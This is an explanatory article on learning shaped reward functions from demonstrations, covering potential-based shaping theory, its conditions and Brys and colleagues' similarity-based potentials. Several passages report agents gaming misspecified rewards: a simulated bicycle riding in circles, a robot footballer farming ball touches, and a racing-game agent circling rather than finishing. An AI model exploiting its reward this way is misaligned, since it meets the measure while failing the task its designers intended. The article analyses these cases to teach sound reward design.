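# Learning shaped reward functions from demonstrations

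## Sparse rewards, demonstrations and shaping

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. After each action the agent receives a number, called the reward, and the learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to maximise the total reward over time. Researchers have used this method to train strong players of Go and backgammon and to control robots. But learning is slow when the reward arrives only at the end of a long task, so practitioners often add extra rewards along the way, a technique called reward shaping. Extra rewards written by hand often teach the wrong behaviour. An alternative is to compute them from demonstrations, which are recordings of a person or a program doing the task.

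### States, rewards and values

The usual mathematical description of a task is a Markov decision process. At each step, the agent takes an action a in state s, the environment moves to a new state s′, and the agent receives a reward r. *Of Mice, Men, and Machines*, from the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics, uses the example of a robot vacuum cleaner. The state might be the robot's location and battery charge, and an action might be to head in some direction. The transition probability T(s, a, s′) is the chance of reaching s′ after taking a in s. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. The reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns a reward to each transition.

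Rewards that come later usually count for less. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the rate, and the return is the discounted sum

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward delayed by 100 steps is multiplied by about 0.37. With γ = 1, delayed rewards are not discounted, and their sum can grow without limit unless the task is sure to end.

A policy π maps states to actions. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows π. The action-value function Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in s and then follows π, so it equals the average of R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) over the possible next states s′. An optimal policy has the highest value in every state, and V∗ and Q∗ denote its value functions. Choosing an action with the largest Q∗(s, a) in each state gives an optimal policy.

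The agent does not start with Q∗ and has to estimate it from experience. Many algorithms do so with a temporal-difference update, a family of methods for which Sutton gave the first formal results in 1988. One common version is Sarsa, named after the five quantities it uses (s, a, r, s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent takes in s′. After each step, Sarsa computes the temporal-difference error

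r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

This is the difference between the old estimate and a slightly better informed one, the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next step. Sarsa then multiplies the error by the learning rate α, a small positive number, and adds the result to the old estimate. Because each estimate depends on the next one, the effect of a reward spreads backwards through the states one update at a time. Under certain conditions the estimates converge to Q∗. *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the standard textbook, covers this in detail.

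### Why a sparse reward makes learning slow

The environment reward defines the task. It is often sparse, meaning that it is rarely informative. The agent gets 1 for success, perhaps −1 for failure, and 0 the rest of the time. A dense reward is informative at most steps. For example, the Max Planck Institute's vacuum robot gains reward for each move toward its charging station and loses reward for each unnecessary loop.

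A reward can be non-zero at every step and still be sparse in this sense. Klassen's lecture slides on shaping, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), describe a grid world in which every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the goal. The penalty is the same in every direction, so it gives the agent no information about where the goal is.

Sparse rewards can leave an agent wandering for a long time before its first success. In a corridor with cells numbered 0 to 100, an agent starts in cell 0 and can step left or right, though a step left from cell 0 leaves it where it is. It receives a reward of 1 on reaching cell 100 and 0 everywhere else. If all Q estimates start at zero, they stay at zero until the first success, so the agent has no basis for preferring right to left and wanders at random. Reaching the end of a corridor of N steps this way takes N(N + 1)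 steps on average, or 10,100 steps here, compared with 100 by the direct route. Doubling the corridor's length roughly quadruples the expected time. If the experimenter stops each attempt after 100 steps, the agent succeeds only if it steps right every time, which has a probability of about 1 in 10³⁰.

The first success changes only one estimate, the one for stepping right from cell 99. If the agent then walked straight to the goal, the estimate for cell 98 would rise, and the next straight walk would raise the one for cell 97. It would take a hundred straight walks to raise the estimate for cell 0.

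Eligibility traces, a fading record of recent choices, remedy the second delay by letting one reward update many earlier estimates at once. Randløv (1998) explains their use in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"). The record's half-life is typically about 35 steps. Traces don't help with the first delay, because there is no reward to spread until the agent happens to reach the goal.

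Randløv's own example was a simulated bicycle. The agent received the bicycle's lean, the lean's first and second derivatives, and the angle and turning speed of the handlebars. At each step it chose how hard to twist the handlebars and how far to shift its weight. The only reward signal was a punishment when the bicycle fell over. Across 40 agents, each fell about 500 times on average before learning to balance for 1,000 seconds. Randløv points to two difficulties. A punishment is one number, while the right action has several components, so the agent cannot work out from it what it should have done instead. A fall may also follow a series of handlebar movements, some of which caused it and some of which had been helping.

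She also sees a large practical advantage in sparse evaluation, because whoever sets the task needs to know only which outcomes are good or bad, not how to achieve them. Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program learned from wins and losses in over a million games against itself. It came to play one opening position differently from the experts, and analysis showed that its way was better. A reward that prescribed expert moves might well have prevented that. So there is good reason to keep a sparse reward as the definition of the task and to supply help separately.

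### Shaping by hand, and the bicycle that rode in circles

In reward shaping, the designer adds a shaping reward F to the environment reward R, and the agent trains on the sum R + F. A University of Queensland textbook describes the additions as small intermediate "fake" rewards that help the learner converge more quickly. In the corridor, a small bonus for each step to the right would give the agent useful information from its first move.

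The agent now optimises R + F, and the best policy for R + F may be a poor one for R. The standard example uses the same bicycle. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) set the agent the harder task of balancing while riding to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. According to a passage from the paper quoted by Klassen, the agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because this behaviour "was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function".

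It is easy to see why. On any circular lap the bicycle spends about half its time approaching a distant goal and the other half receding from it. Suppose the bonus is proportional to the ground gained. Then a lap of radius 50 metres earns the bonus for 100 metres of approach, pays nothing for the 100 metres of retreat, and ends where it began. The next lap earns the same again. There was nothing wrong with the learning algorithm, which had found a profitable policy for the reward it was given. (Randløv and Alstrøm did go on to solve the combined task.)

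Klassen reduces the problem to a chain of four states and a goal. Every move gives a reward of −1, except the move into the goal, which gives 100. A designer adds a bonus of 3 for each move toward the goal except the last, so a step forward now gives 2 and a step back still gives −1. A step forward followed by a step back therefore gives a net reward of 1. Without discounting, the agent can repeat this forever and collect more reward than it could by any path to the goal.

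Whether looping yields more reward than going straight to the goal depends on the discount factor γ and the size of the bonus, which a designer may have chosen for other reasons. With γ = 0.99, looping forever is worth about 51 from the first state and going straight to the goal about 103, so the shaped reward does no harm. With γ = 0.999, looping is worth about 501 and going to the goal about 106. Without discounting, the loop loses reward if the bonus is below 2. A designer can check this on paper for a chain of four states, but nobody can list all the loops for a simulated bicycle, whose angles and speeds are continuous.

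Besides causing loops of movement, an added reward can outweigh the environment reward. Brown University (2024) lecture slides describe a robot footballer that earns its environment reward by scoring goals and an added reward for getting the ball. The rewards for touching the ball eventually add up to more than the reward for scoring. For a similar failure, the slides suggest carefully balancing the scale of each reward, but note that this is tricky in practice.

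*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traced well-known failures of this kind to shaping rewards that are not potential-based. A potential-based reward has the form F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is a function that assigns a number to each state. Shaping rewards of this form are guaranteed to leave the optimal policies unchanged, but someone still has to find a useful Φ.

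### Demonstrations, and why copying them is not enough

In *Learning From Demonstration*, Schaal (1997) observed that humans rarely learn a task from scratch and instead take initial biases and strategies from instruction and from watching others. He proposed priming a reinforcement learner in the same way, for instance by setting its initial value function from demonstrations.

A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states, with or without the actions taken. It may come from a human expert or from an artificial source such as a planner or a trained policy. In *Boosting Reinforcement Learning and Planning with Demonstrations*, Mu and Su (2023) survey what researchers extract from demonstrations, including policies, reusable skills, models of the environment and rewards.

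The most direct way to use demonstrations is to copy them, without any reward. Behaviour cloning does this by using supervised learning to train a policy that predicts the demonstrator's action from the state. It is simple and works well enough to be used on real robot arms. But it requires recorded actions, so it cannot learn from ordinary video, which contains only camera images of the states.

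Behavioral cloning also has a coverage problem. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) uses a 20 × 20 grid in which the agent starts in one corner and receives a reward of 1 only on reaching the opposite corner. A perfect demonstration takes 38 moves and visits 39 of the 400 cells, so the cloned policy has to extrapolate to the other 361. This matters because small errors push the clone off the demonstrated path. A clone that picks a wrong action 1% of the time has an 87% chance of at least one mistake in 200 steps, and after a mistake it may be in a state that no demonstrator visited, where further mistakes are more likely. Mu and Su call the gap between the demonstrated states and the policy's own states distributional shift.

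As Mu and Su put it, an agent that only imitates cannot outperform the demonstrator, and the available demonstrations are often poor. A common solution is to clone the demonstrator first and then continue with reinforcement learning, as the builders of the Go program AlphaGo did with human games. But if the reward is sparse, the agent may need more help than a good starting policy, and if there is no reward at, all reinforcement learning cannot begin. A reward function learned from the demonstrations can supplement the sparse reward in the first case and supply the missing reward in the second.

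### A hint, or the whole task

In the first setting, an environment reward R already defines the task. The demonstrations supply only a shaping reward F, which steers exploration while R still determines what counts as success. The corridor with its single reward in cell 100 and the grid of Behboudian and colleagues are both tasks of this kind.

In the second setting, the function learned from demonstrations is the agent's only reward, so it defines the task. The best-known source of such functions is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function under which the observed behaviour is optimal or likely. Mu and Su also describe a simpler source, the goal classifier. Its designers train a network to distinguish images of the goal from successful attempts from counterexamples from failed ones, and use the network's output as the reward.

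The same learned function can be used in either setting. For example, a designer could also add the goal classifier's output as a hint to an existing reward. But an error has different effects in the two settings. Suppose the demonstrator in the corridor stopped to rest in cell 60, and the learned function scores each cell by how often it appears in the recordings. Cell 60 gets the top score. If that score is the agent's only reward, the best policy is to walk to cell 60 and stay there. More training will make the agent do this more reliably, and the numbers in the training log will look normal.

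When the environment provides a reward R, the designer can detect the same error because the agent's total from R stays at zero. The error can still prevent the agent from learning to reach the goal. If the designer rewards the agent with a score of 1 for every step in cell 60, then with γ = 0.99 staying there forever is worth 100, while the goal is worth at most 1. If the designer instead uses the score as Φ in Ng and colleagues' form, walking to cell 100 remains optimal and the misleading score can only slow training.

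The two settings also need different tests. A hint is useful if the agent reaches the same score on R in fewer attempts than it needs without the hint. A learned function that stands alone has no such baseline, so researchers have to judge the resulting behaviour by an outside measure, such as a count of successes that the agent never received as reward. Rewards that are not learned can also need an outside measure. OpenAI described an agent in a racing game that maximised the game's own reward by going around in circles instead of finishing the race. Observers recognised the failure only because they knew the agent was supposed to finish.

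## Potential functions and what they guarantee

Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle rode in circles because retreating from the goal cost it nothing. The potential-based reward of Ng and colleagues makes the retreat cost what the approach earned:

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The γ in the shaping reward must be the task's discount factor. If Φ is minus the distance to the goal and there is no discounting, an agent that loops back to its starting state receives zero total shaping reward for the loop.

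Their theorem is that a policy is optimal for R + F if and only if it is optimal for R. This property, called policy invariance, holds for any Φ, even a misleading one, and the designer does not need to know the transition probabilities. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping* (2025), Porteus established a similar result in 1975 under the name "transformation method".

### Why the optimal policies stay the same

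A short proof, which Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, also use, adds up the shaping rewards along one trajectory. Suppose the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. With discounting, the three shaping rewards are

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)

γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)

γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

The potentials of s₁ and s₂ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. After n steps, the shaped return G′ and the original return G are related by

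G′ = G + γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If the task goes on forever, γ is below 1 and Φ stays within finite bounds, then γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which the agent cannot influence, because it is in s₀ before it acts. Averaging over all trajectories that start with action a in state s gives

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

Shaping lowers the value of every action in a state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action remains the best. Klassen derives this result another way, by subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of the recursive equation that defines Q∗ and showing that Q∗ − Φ satisfies the corresponding equation for the shaped task.

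The identity holds for every policy, so a policy whose value is 0.05 below the optimum under R + F is also 0.05 below it under R. This matters because most agents stop learning short of the optimum.

Without discounting, the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) does not shrink, so the theorem needs further conditions. Klassen lists three: there is an absorbing state, which the agent cannot leave and where it earns no more reward; every policy reaches this state with probability 1; and its potential is zero.

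The telescoping sum also shows that a potential cannot define a task by itself. It can only guide learning when added to a reward that already defines the task. If the environment reward is zero everywhere, every policy has the return −Φ(s₀), so all policies are optimal.

### A corridor with the ideal potential

A shorter version of the earlier corridor has five cells, numbered 0 to 4. Entering cell 4 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and γ = 0.9. The optimal value V∗ is 1 in cell 3, 0.9 in cell 2, 0.81 in cell 1 and 0.729 in cell 0. Let Φ equal V∗ in these four cells, and let Φ(4) = 0.

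| Step | R | F = 0.9Φ(s′) − Φ(s) | R + F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 → 1 | 0 | 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.729 = 0 | 0 |
| 1 → 2 | 0 | 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0 | 0 |
| 2 → 3 | 0 | 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0 | 0 |
| 3 → 4 | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 |
| 3 → 2 | 0 | 0.9 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.19 | −0.19 |
| 2 → 1 | 0 | 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171 | −0.171 |
| 1 → 0 | 0 | 0.9 × 0.729 − 0.81 ≈ −0.154 | −0.154 |
| 0 → 0 | 0 | 0.9 × 0.729 − 0.729 ≈ −0.073 | −0.073 |

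Every correct step earns 0 in total, and every mistake immediately earns a negative amount. The agent can therefore tell which step is right by comparing the rewards for stepping left and right, without waiting for a distant reward. V∗ is the ideal potential in the sense that setting Φ = V∗ has this effect in any task, because then Q′ = Q∗ − V∗, which is zero for an optimal action and negative for any other.

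An agent that already had V∗ would have little left to learn, so designers have to approximate it. Ng and colleagues tried this on a grid where each attempted move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes in a random direction, and each step gives a reward of −1. Klassen explains that an attempted move toward the goal makes roughly 0.8 cells of progress, so a reasonable estimate of V∗ is minus the number of cells to the goal divided by 0.8. In a harder version, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal, and the estimate depended on how many flags it had already collected.

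Demonstrations are another source of value estimates. A state that appears late in a successful demonstration probably has a high value. A designer could, for example, place a Gaussian bump of potential around each demonstrated state.

### In what sense the form is necessary

An added reward that does not come from a potential can still be harmless in a particular task. The bonus of 3 in Klassen's chain of four states did no harm with γ = 0.99. No potential can produce this bonus, because with a potential all endless paths from the same state collect the same total, whereas this bonus gives more to an agent that takes two steps forward before going back and forth. But the bonus is harmless only if the reward at the goal is large enough. If that reward were 40 instead of 100, going straight to the goal from the first state would be worth about 45, while looping would still be worth about 51.

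Ng and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions about the task, any added reward that is not potential-based may lead to suboptimal policies. Jenner and colleagues give a more precise version. They start from a list of possible transitions and call an added reward F "optimality-preserving" if it leaves the optimal policies unchanged for every reward function R and all transition probabilities compatible with the list. They prove that only potential-based rewards have this property when γ is below 1, rewards are bounded, and the task has "distinguishing actions". This last condition means that wherever a state has two possible successors, two different actions can lead to them.

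Some condition of this kind is necessary. If each state had only one action, there would be only one policy, and no added reward could make it suboptimal. The 1999 result required invariance under arbitrary transition dynamics. Jenner and colleagues show that potential-based shaping remains the only safe form even if the designer knows that some transitions are impossible, such as a jump from cell 0 to cell 4.

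The requirement that the same F work for every R also matters. Doubling all the rewards amounts to adding F = R and never changes the optimal policies, but this F is only safe for that particular R. A designer who knows the task well can therefore sometimes use a bonus that isn't derived from a potential, but has to check that it is harmless, which is unnecessary with a potential.

### Potentials that depend on the action

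Advice is often about actions, such as "turn left here", rather than about which states are good. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, extended the method to potentials Φ(s, a) that depend on both. In the version that looks ahead to the next action a′, the shaping reward is

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

The sum telescopes as before and leaves

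Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s, a)

The subtracted amount now differs between actions, so the action with the largest Q′ may not be the best one. In cell 3 of the corridor, Q∗ is 1 for stepping right and 0.81 for stepping left. Suppose the designer correctly advises stepping right by setting Φ(3, right) = 1 and Φ(3, left) = 0. After learning, Q′ is 0 for right and 0.81 for left, so an agent that chose the action with the largest Q′ would step left, against the advice.

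The agent has to choose actions by Q′ + Φ instead, which restores the original values of 1 and 0.81. A later method for turning arbitrary advice into a potential applied this correction incorrectly and lost the guarantee.

### Potentials that change during learning

Programs that build a potential automatically usually keep revising it while the agent learns. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that this is compatible with policy invariance if the program evaluates each potential at the time the agent reaches the state:

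F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

Here t and t′ are the times at which the agent arrived in s and s′. The condition follows from the telescoping sum, which cancels only if the program subtracts the same amount on leaving a state that it added on entering. Suppose the potential of a cell is 0.5 when the agent enters and rises to 0.8 before it leaves. If the program subtracts 0.8, a difference of 0.3 stays in the return. The simple fix is to store the potential on arrival and reuse it on departure.

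Devlin and Kudenko tested an extreme case, a potential that never settles. Their agent had to solve a maze whose shortest route took 41 steps. It received −1 per step and +100 at the goal. In one condition, each state the agent entered received a new random potential between 0 and 50. In another, the random potential lay between 0 and the state's distance from the goal, which tended to draw the agent away from the goal. Over 100 repetitions of 1,000 episodes each, agents in both conditions learned the 41-step route, but more slowly than agents without shaping.

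This experiment contradicted an earlier view that an agent cannot converge until its shaping reward does. However, a changing potential can still distort the agent's estimates before it converges. The proof compares the returns of actions taken at the same moment, whereas a table of Q estimates mixes updates from different moments. If the agent last tried one action when Φ(s) was 10 and another when it was 40, their estimates can differ by up to 30 because of timing alone. In Devlin and Kudenko's maze, the potentials were random draws from a fixed range and the learning rate was only 0.05, so such differences tended to average out. A potential that drifts in one direction lacks this averaging effect.

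With several learning agents, the guarantee is weaker. Potential-based shaping preserves the Nash equilibria, which are the combinations of policies where no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. But it can affect which equilibrium the agents reach. In a two-player coordination game, Devlin and Kudenko's unshaped agents learned the best joint policy less than 10% of the time, and agents with random dynamic potentials learned it more often.

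### The end of an episode

Most experiments use episodes that end at a goal, at a failure or after a fixed number of steps. The return then contains the leftover term γⁿΦ(sₙ), where n is the number of steps in the episode and sₙ is the final state. Because the agent's actions affect where and when the episode ends, this term can change the optimal policy.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two goals. Entering g₁ earns 0 and entering g₂ earns 100, so the agent should choose g₂. But the designer has set Φ(g₁) = 1000 and Φ(g₂) = 10, and the state before them has potential 0. The shaped reward is 1000γ for g₁ and 100 + 10γ for g₂, so the agent prefers g₁ whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1, and almost every discount factor in use is far higher than that.

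The correct fix is to set Φ(sₙ) = 0 for whatever state ends the episode. The last shaping reward is then −Φ(sₙ₋₁), which cancels the potential that the agent had built up. In earlier work, Grześ had proposed omitting the shaping reward on the last step instead. He explains that this fails because the states just before the two goals can also have unequal potentials, which causes the same problem one step earlier.

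This condition is still needed when there is only one goal. If the designer of the five-cell corridor set Φ(4) = −2, the last two terms for entering cell 4 would be 1 and 0.9 × (−2), for a net loss of 0.8. The agent would do better to wander forever. But if there is no discounting and every policy ends at the same goal, the leftover term is the same constant for all policies and doesn't change their ranking.

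The zero-potential condition also applies to episodes that the experimenter cuts off at a step limit, if the learner treats the cutoff as the end of the return. The state where the episode stops must then have zero potential in that episode, though it can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it. If the learner instead treats the cutoff as an interruption and still estimates the value of what would have followed, the state should keep its potential, because the value estimate for the next state, s′, already contains the matching −Φ(s′).

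### Shaping as a choice of starting values

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, found that adding the potential to the initial Q estimates is a simpler way to get the same effect as potential-based shaping. He compared two agents that use Q-learning, which works like Sarsa but uses the largest Q estimate in s′ instead of the estimate for the next action taken. One agent starts with estimates Q₀(s, a) and receives the shaping reward F. The other starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s) and receives no shaping reward.

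Suppose both agents have the same experience: action a in state s, reward r, next state s′. If the unshaped agent's estimates are still higher by exactly Φ, its temporal-difference error is

r + γ[max Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

Rearranging gives r + F + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a), which is the shaped agent's error. Both agents therefore change their estimates by the same amount, so the difference between their tables stays Φ(s) throughout learning.

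Wiewiora concludes that the learners also behave alike by assuming that they choose actions based on the differences between the Q estimates in a state, not their absolute size. He calls such policies advantage-based. They include greedy policies, which choose the action with the largest estimate, and ε-greedy policies, which do the same but pick a random action with a small probability ε. Adding Φ(s) to every estimate in a state does not change the differences, so these policies choose actions in the same way. The result also covers Sarsa and eligibility traces.

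For a task small enough to store in a table, a designer can therefore put the potential into the starting values and leave the rewards unchanged. That is harder with a neural network, whose initial outputs depend on random weights, so shaping is still useful there. The equivalence also fails for dynamic potentials. Devlin and Kudenko show that no choice of starting values can reproduce changes in the potential after learning has begun.

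The equivalence also explains why terminal states need zero potential. The agent receives no reward after an episode ends, so the value of a terminal state is zero, and a non-zero starting value there would be an error that the agent never corrects.

### Why the guarantee does not cover speed

The theorem covers which policies are optimal, not how quickly an agent finds one. A potential can satisfy every condition and still slow learning down, as the random potentials in the maze did. Wiewiora's equivalence may explain why, since researchers already knew that starting values have a large effect on learning time. Wiewiora cites work by Koenig and Simmons on goal-reaching tasks, where the time to find the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions if starting values are below the true ones. If they are above the true ones, the time grows only polynomially in deterministic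 environments, because results that are worse than expected push the agent toward actions it has not tried.

Even the ideal potential can fail to help. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) set Φ = V∗ on a 25 × 25 grid with a reward only at the goal. When all Q estimates started at 1 or at −1, the agent did not converge within 100,000 training steps. When they started at 0, it learned quickly but took much longer to become stable. Starting them slightly below the value of the optimal actions removed that instability.

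The explanation lies in the first update. If all estimates start at the same value Q₀, the estimate for a step between non-terminal states rises when

R + F > (1 − γ)Q₀

and falls when R + F is smaller. In the five-cell corridor with Φ = V∗, correct steps earn 0 and mistakes earn between −0.073 and −0.19. The effect of the starting value is easy to calculate:

- If Q₀ is 1, the threshold is 0.1. Every estimate falls on its first update, including those for correct steps. Whatever the agent has just tried looks worse than what it has not tried, so it has to try everything, often several times.
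- If Q₀ is −1, the threshold is −0.1. Bumping into the wall in cell 0 earns −0.073, so the estimate for this mistake rises. If the agent tries it first, it will continue to bump into the wall until random exploration has made it step right often enough.
- If Q₀ is −0.5, the threshold is −0.05. The estimates for correct steps rise and those for all mistakes fall, so the agent repeats each correct step as soon as it has found it.

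The optimal policy is the same in all three cases.

### Shifting the potential by a constant

In a neural network, a designer cannot easily choose Q₀, but can change the potential to suit it. Müller and Kudenko subtract the same constant from the potential of every non-terminal state:

Φ_b(s) = Φ(s) − b/(1 − γ)

The shift adds b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r to the reward for every step that does not end the episode, where Q₀ is the initial value estimate and r is the environment's usual reward per step. The estimate for a step then rises on its first update exactly when γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) is positive, whatever the values of Q₀ and r. When r is 0, the shift is equivalent to subtracting Q₀ from the potential, so by Wiewiora's result the agent behaves like an unshaped agent whose estimates start at Φ(s).

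Müller and Kudenko tested the shift on a grid, using a potential based on distance to the goal and starting estimates of −1, 0 and 1. When the only reward was at the goal, the agent converged to the optimal policy within 250,000 training steps only if b matched the formula. The test was very favourable because distance to the goal is a perfect guide on an open grid.

The results were less reliable when the agent received −1 per step. Again only the matching shift could lead to the optimal policy in the time allowed, but some runs converged very quickly and others did not converge. This happened because the shift leaves the potential at the end of an episode at zero. With γ = 0.95 and Q₀ = 0, the formula gives b = 1 and lowers every other potential by 20. Any step that ends an episode then earns a shaping reward of about 20, even if the episode ended only because it reached the 250-step limit.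 Some agents kept returning to a place where an earlier episode had run out of time.

Müller and Kudenko also tried the method with DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, on two standard control problems. They averaged ten training runs for each setting:

- In Cart Pole, the agent moves a cart to balance a pole and receives +1 per step. The potential was higher the more upright the pole was. With b at or below zero, agents reliably learned faster than without shaping. With b above zero, their performance stayed close to zero.
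- In Mountain Car, the agent has to rock a car back and forth to get out of a valley and receives −1 per step. The potential was the car's speed. Only b = 0 and b = 1 solved the task reliably, and b = 1 gave the best policies.

The formula predicts b ≈ −1 for Cart Pole and b ≈ 1 for Mountain Car. The networks' initial estimates barely affect these predictions, because they mostly lay between −1 and 1 and so contribute at most 0.01 at γ = 0.99. The Mountain Car result fits the prediction closely. The Cart Pole result supports only the predicted sign, since the exact value made little difference there. Both are small problems with hand-written potentials, so they are weak evidence about potentials learned from demonstrations. But they show that adding a constant, which carries no information about the task, can determine whether shaping helps.

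Multiplying the potential by a large constant can mislead the agent early in learning. Suppose value estimates start at zero and the reward at the goal is 1. If the cell before the goal has a potential of 5, the final, correct step gets a shaped reward of 1 − 5 = −4. Müller and Kudenko derive from this that potentials should span a range of no more than 1 when the reward is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. With a wider range, the first updates discourage the agent from reaching the goal or encourage it to end the episode somewhere else.

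### Small steps and continuous potentials

Discounting causes another problem when the potential changes smoothly. Suppose a step raises a positive potential by a small amount δ. The shaping reward is γ(Φ(s) + δ) − Φ(s), which is negative whenever

δ < Φ(s)(1 − γ)/γ

For example, let the potential be the fraction of a 200-step task that the agent has completed, so that each correct step raises it by 0.005. With γ = 0.99, the shaping reward for a correct step is 0.00495 − 0.01Φ(s). This is positive at the start but turns negative just before the halfway point, after which correct steps are penalized. A step backwards is penalized more, so the actions are still ranked correctly. But if the agent's value estimates started at zero, a correct step it has tried looks worse than a wrong one it has not.

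With negative potentials, by contrast, a small step in the wrong direction can earn a positive shaping reward. In both cases, the range of affected steps widens as the potential gets further from zero. Müller and Kudenko conclude that no continuous potential can give the right sign to every small change in both directions.

Their partial remedy is to use B raised to the power Φ(s) as the potential, with B above 1. The sign of the shaping reward for a step forward then depends only on δ, and it is positive if B raised to the power δ exceeds 1/γ. With their base of 32 and γ = 0.99, δ must be above about 0.003, so all 200 steps in the example would earn a positive shaping reward. Smaller steps forward would still earn a negative one.

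### A guarantee about speed, for a different method

Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) proved in *Unpacking Reward Shaping* that prior knowledge can speed up learning, but they did not use the shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). They added an approximate value function Ṽ to UCBVI, an algorithm that explores by giving a bonus to actions it has rarely tried. They scaled the bonuses by Ṽ, so that the agent spends less effort exploring states where Ṽ is low, and capped the agent's value estimates at βṼ, with β chosen large enough that βṼ is never below V∗.

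The cap lets the agent rule out parts of the task. If an action looks worse than the best alternative even under the optimistic value βṼ, the agent stops choosing it after a limited number of tries. It also stops visiting states it can reach only through such actions. Gupta and colleagues bound the regret, the total reward the agent loses during learning compared with the optimal policy. The main term of their bound depends on the number of states that Ṽ cannot rule out, rather than the total number.

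The experiments used small mazes, with Ṽ made by multiplying V∗ in each state by a random factor. The gain was large when the agent started in the middle of a double corridor with the goal on one side, because Ṽ let it ignore the other half. The gain was much smaller in a single corridor, where there was little to rule out. Moderate errors in Ṽ made little difference, but large ones slowed learning.

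These results do not carry over directly to ordinary potential-based shaping, and the condition on β can be hard to meet with demonstrations. If a function learned from demonstrations is zero in states far from the demonstrated ones, no β can raise it to V∗ there, so the proof does not apply.

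## Similarity to demonstrated states as a potential

A designer who has demonstrations but no estimate of V∗ can give a high potential to behaviour that resembles the demonstrator's. Brys, Harutyunyan and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning from Demonstration through Shaping* (2015), developed this idea for tasks that already have an environment reward. They argue that designers can often write a very sparse reward, such as one for reaching the goal or failing irrecoverably, even when they cannot write an informative one. The demonstrations then serve only as a hint, so the demonstrator need not be an expert.

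### Turning a recording into a potential

The recording has to include actions, because the method compares pairs of a state and an action. Brys and colleagues first rescale every state variable to run from 0 to 1, so that a cart's position and a pole's angle count equally. They then measure how similar the agent's state s is to a demonstrated state s_d:

g(s, s_d) = exp(−½ (s − s_d)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − s_d))

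This is a Gaussian bell curve without the constant that normally makes its total area 1, so it peaks at 1 when s = s_d. The covariance matrix Σ controls the bell's width in each direction. Brys and colleagues set Σ = σI, where I is the identity matrix and σ is a constant. This makes the bell equally wide in all directions and reduces the formula to exp(−d²/2σ), where d is the straight-line distance between the two states.

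| Distance d | Similarity with σ = 0.2 | Similarity with σ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.0001 |

Brys and colleagues used σ = 0.2 for Cart Pole, the pole-balancing task. Here σ is a variance, so the bell's standard deviation is about 0.45, nearly half the range of a variable. Cart Pole has four state variables, and a demonstrated state in the middle of their ranges has a similarity of at least 0.08 to every other state.

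If the agent's action differs from the demonstrated one, the similarity is zero. The potential of a pair is its highest similarity to any demonstrated pair with the same action:

Φ(s, a) = max g(s, s_d), taken over all demonstrated pairs (s_d, a)

Suppose the demonstrator pushed the cart left in a state at distance 0.1 from the agent's state, and right in a state at distance 0.3. If these are the nearest examples of each action, pushing left has a potential of 0.98 and pushing right 0.80. The action with the highest potential is always the one taken in the nearest demonstrated state. An agent that followed only the potential would therefore repeat the demonstrator's action from that state, which is nearest-neighbour classification.

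Because the formula takes a maximum rather than a sum, ten recordings of the same choice have the same effect as one. This also makes the potential fast to compute. A program can store the recorded states in a k-d tree, a data structure for finding the closest point quickly, and evaluate the bell curve once per action.

### Shaping rewards and starting values

Brys and colleagues use the potential in two ways. In the first, they add the look-ahead shaping reward F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) to the environment reward. In the second, they leave the rewards unchanged and set the initial Q estimates to the potential, so that Q₀(s, a) = Φ(s, a).

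Starting values can help a great deal in the corridor of cells 0 to 100. Suppose a single demonstration goes straight to the goal. In every cell on the way, the estimate starts at 1 for stepping right and 0 for stepping left. An agent that picks the action with the larger estimate reaches the goal in 100 steps on its first attempt, instead of wandering at random. Starting values do not change the reward, so learning still converges to Q∗ under the usual conditions, however bad the demonstration was.

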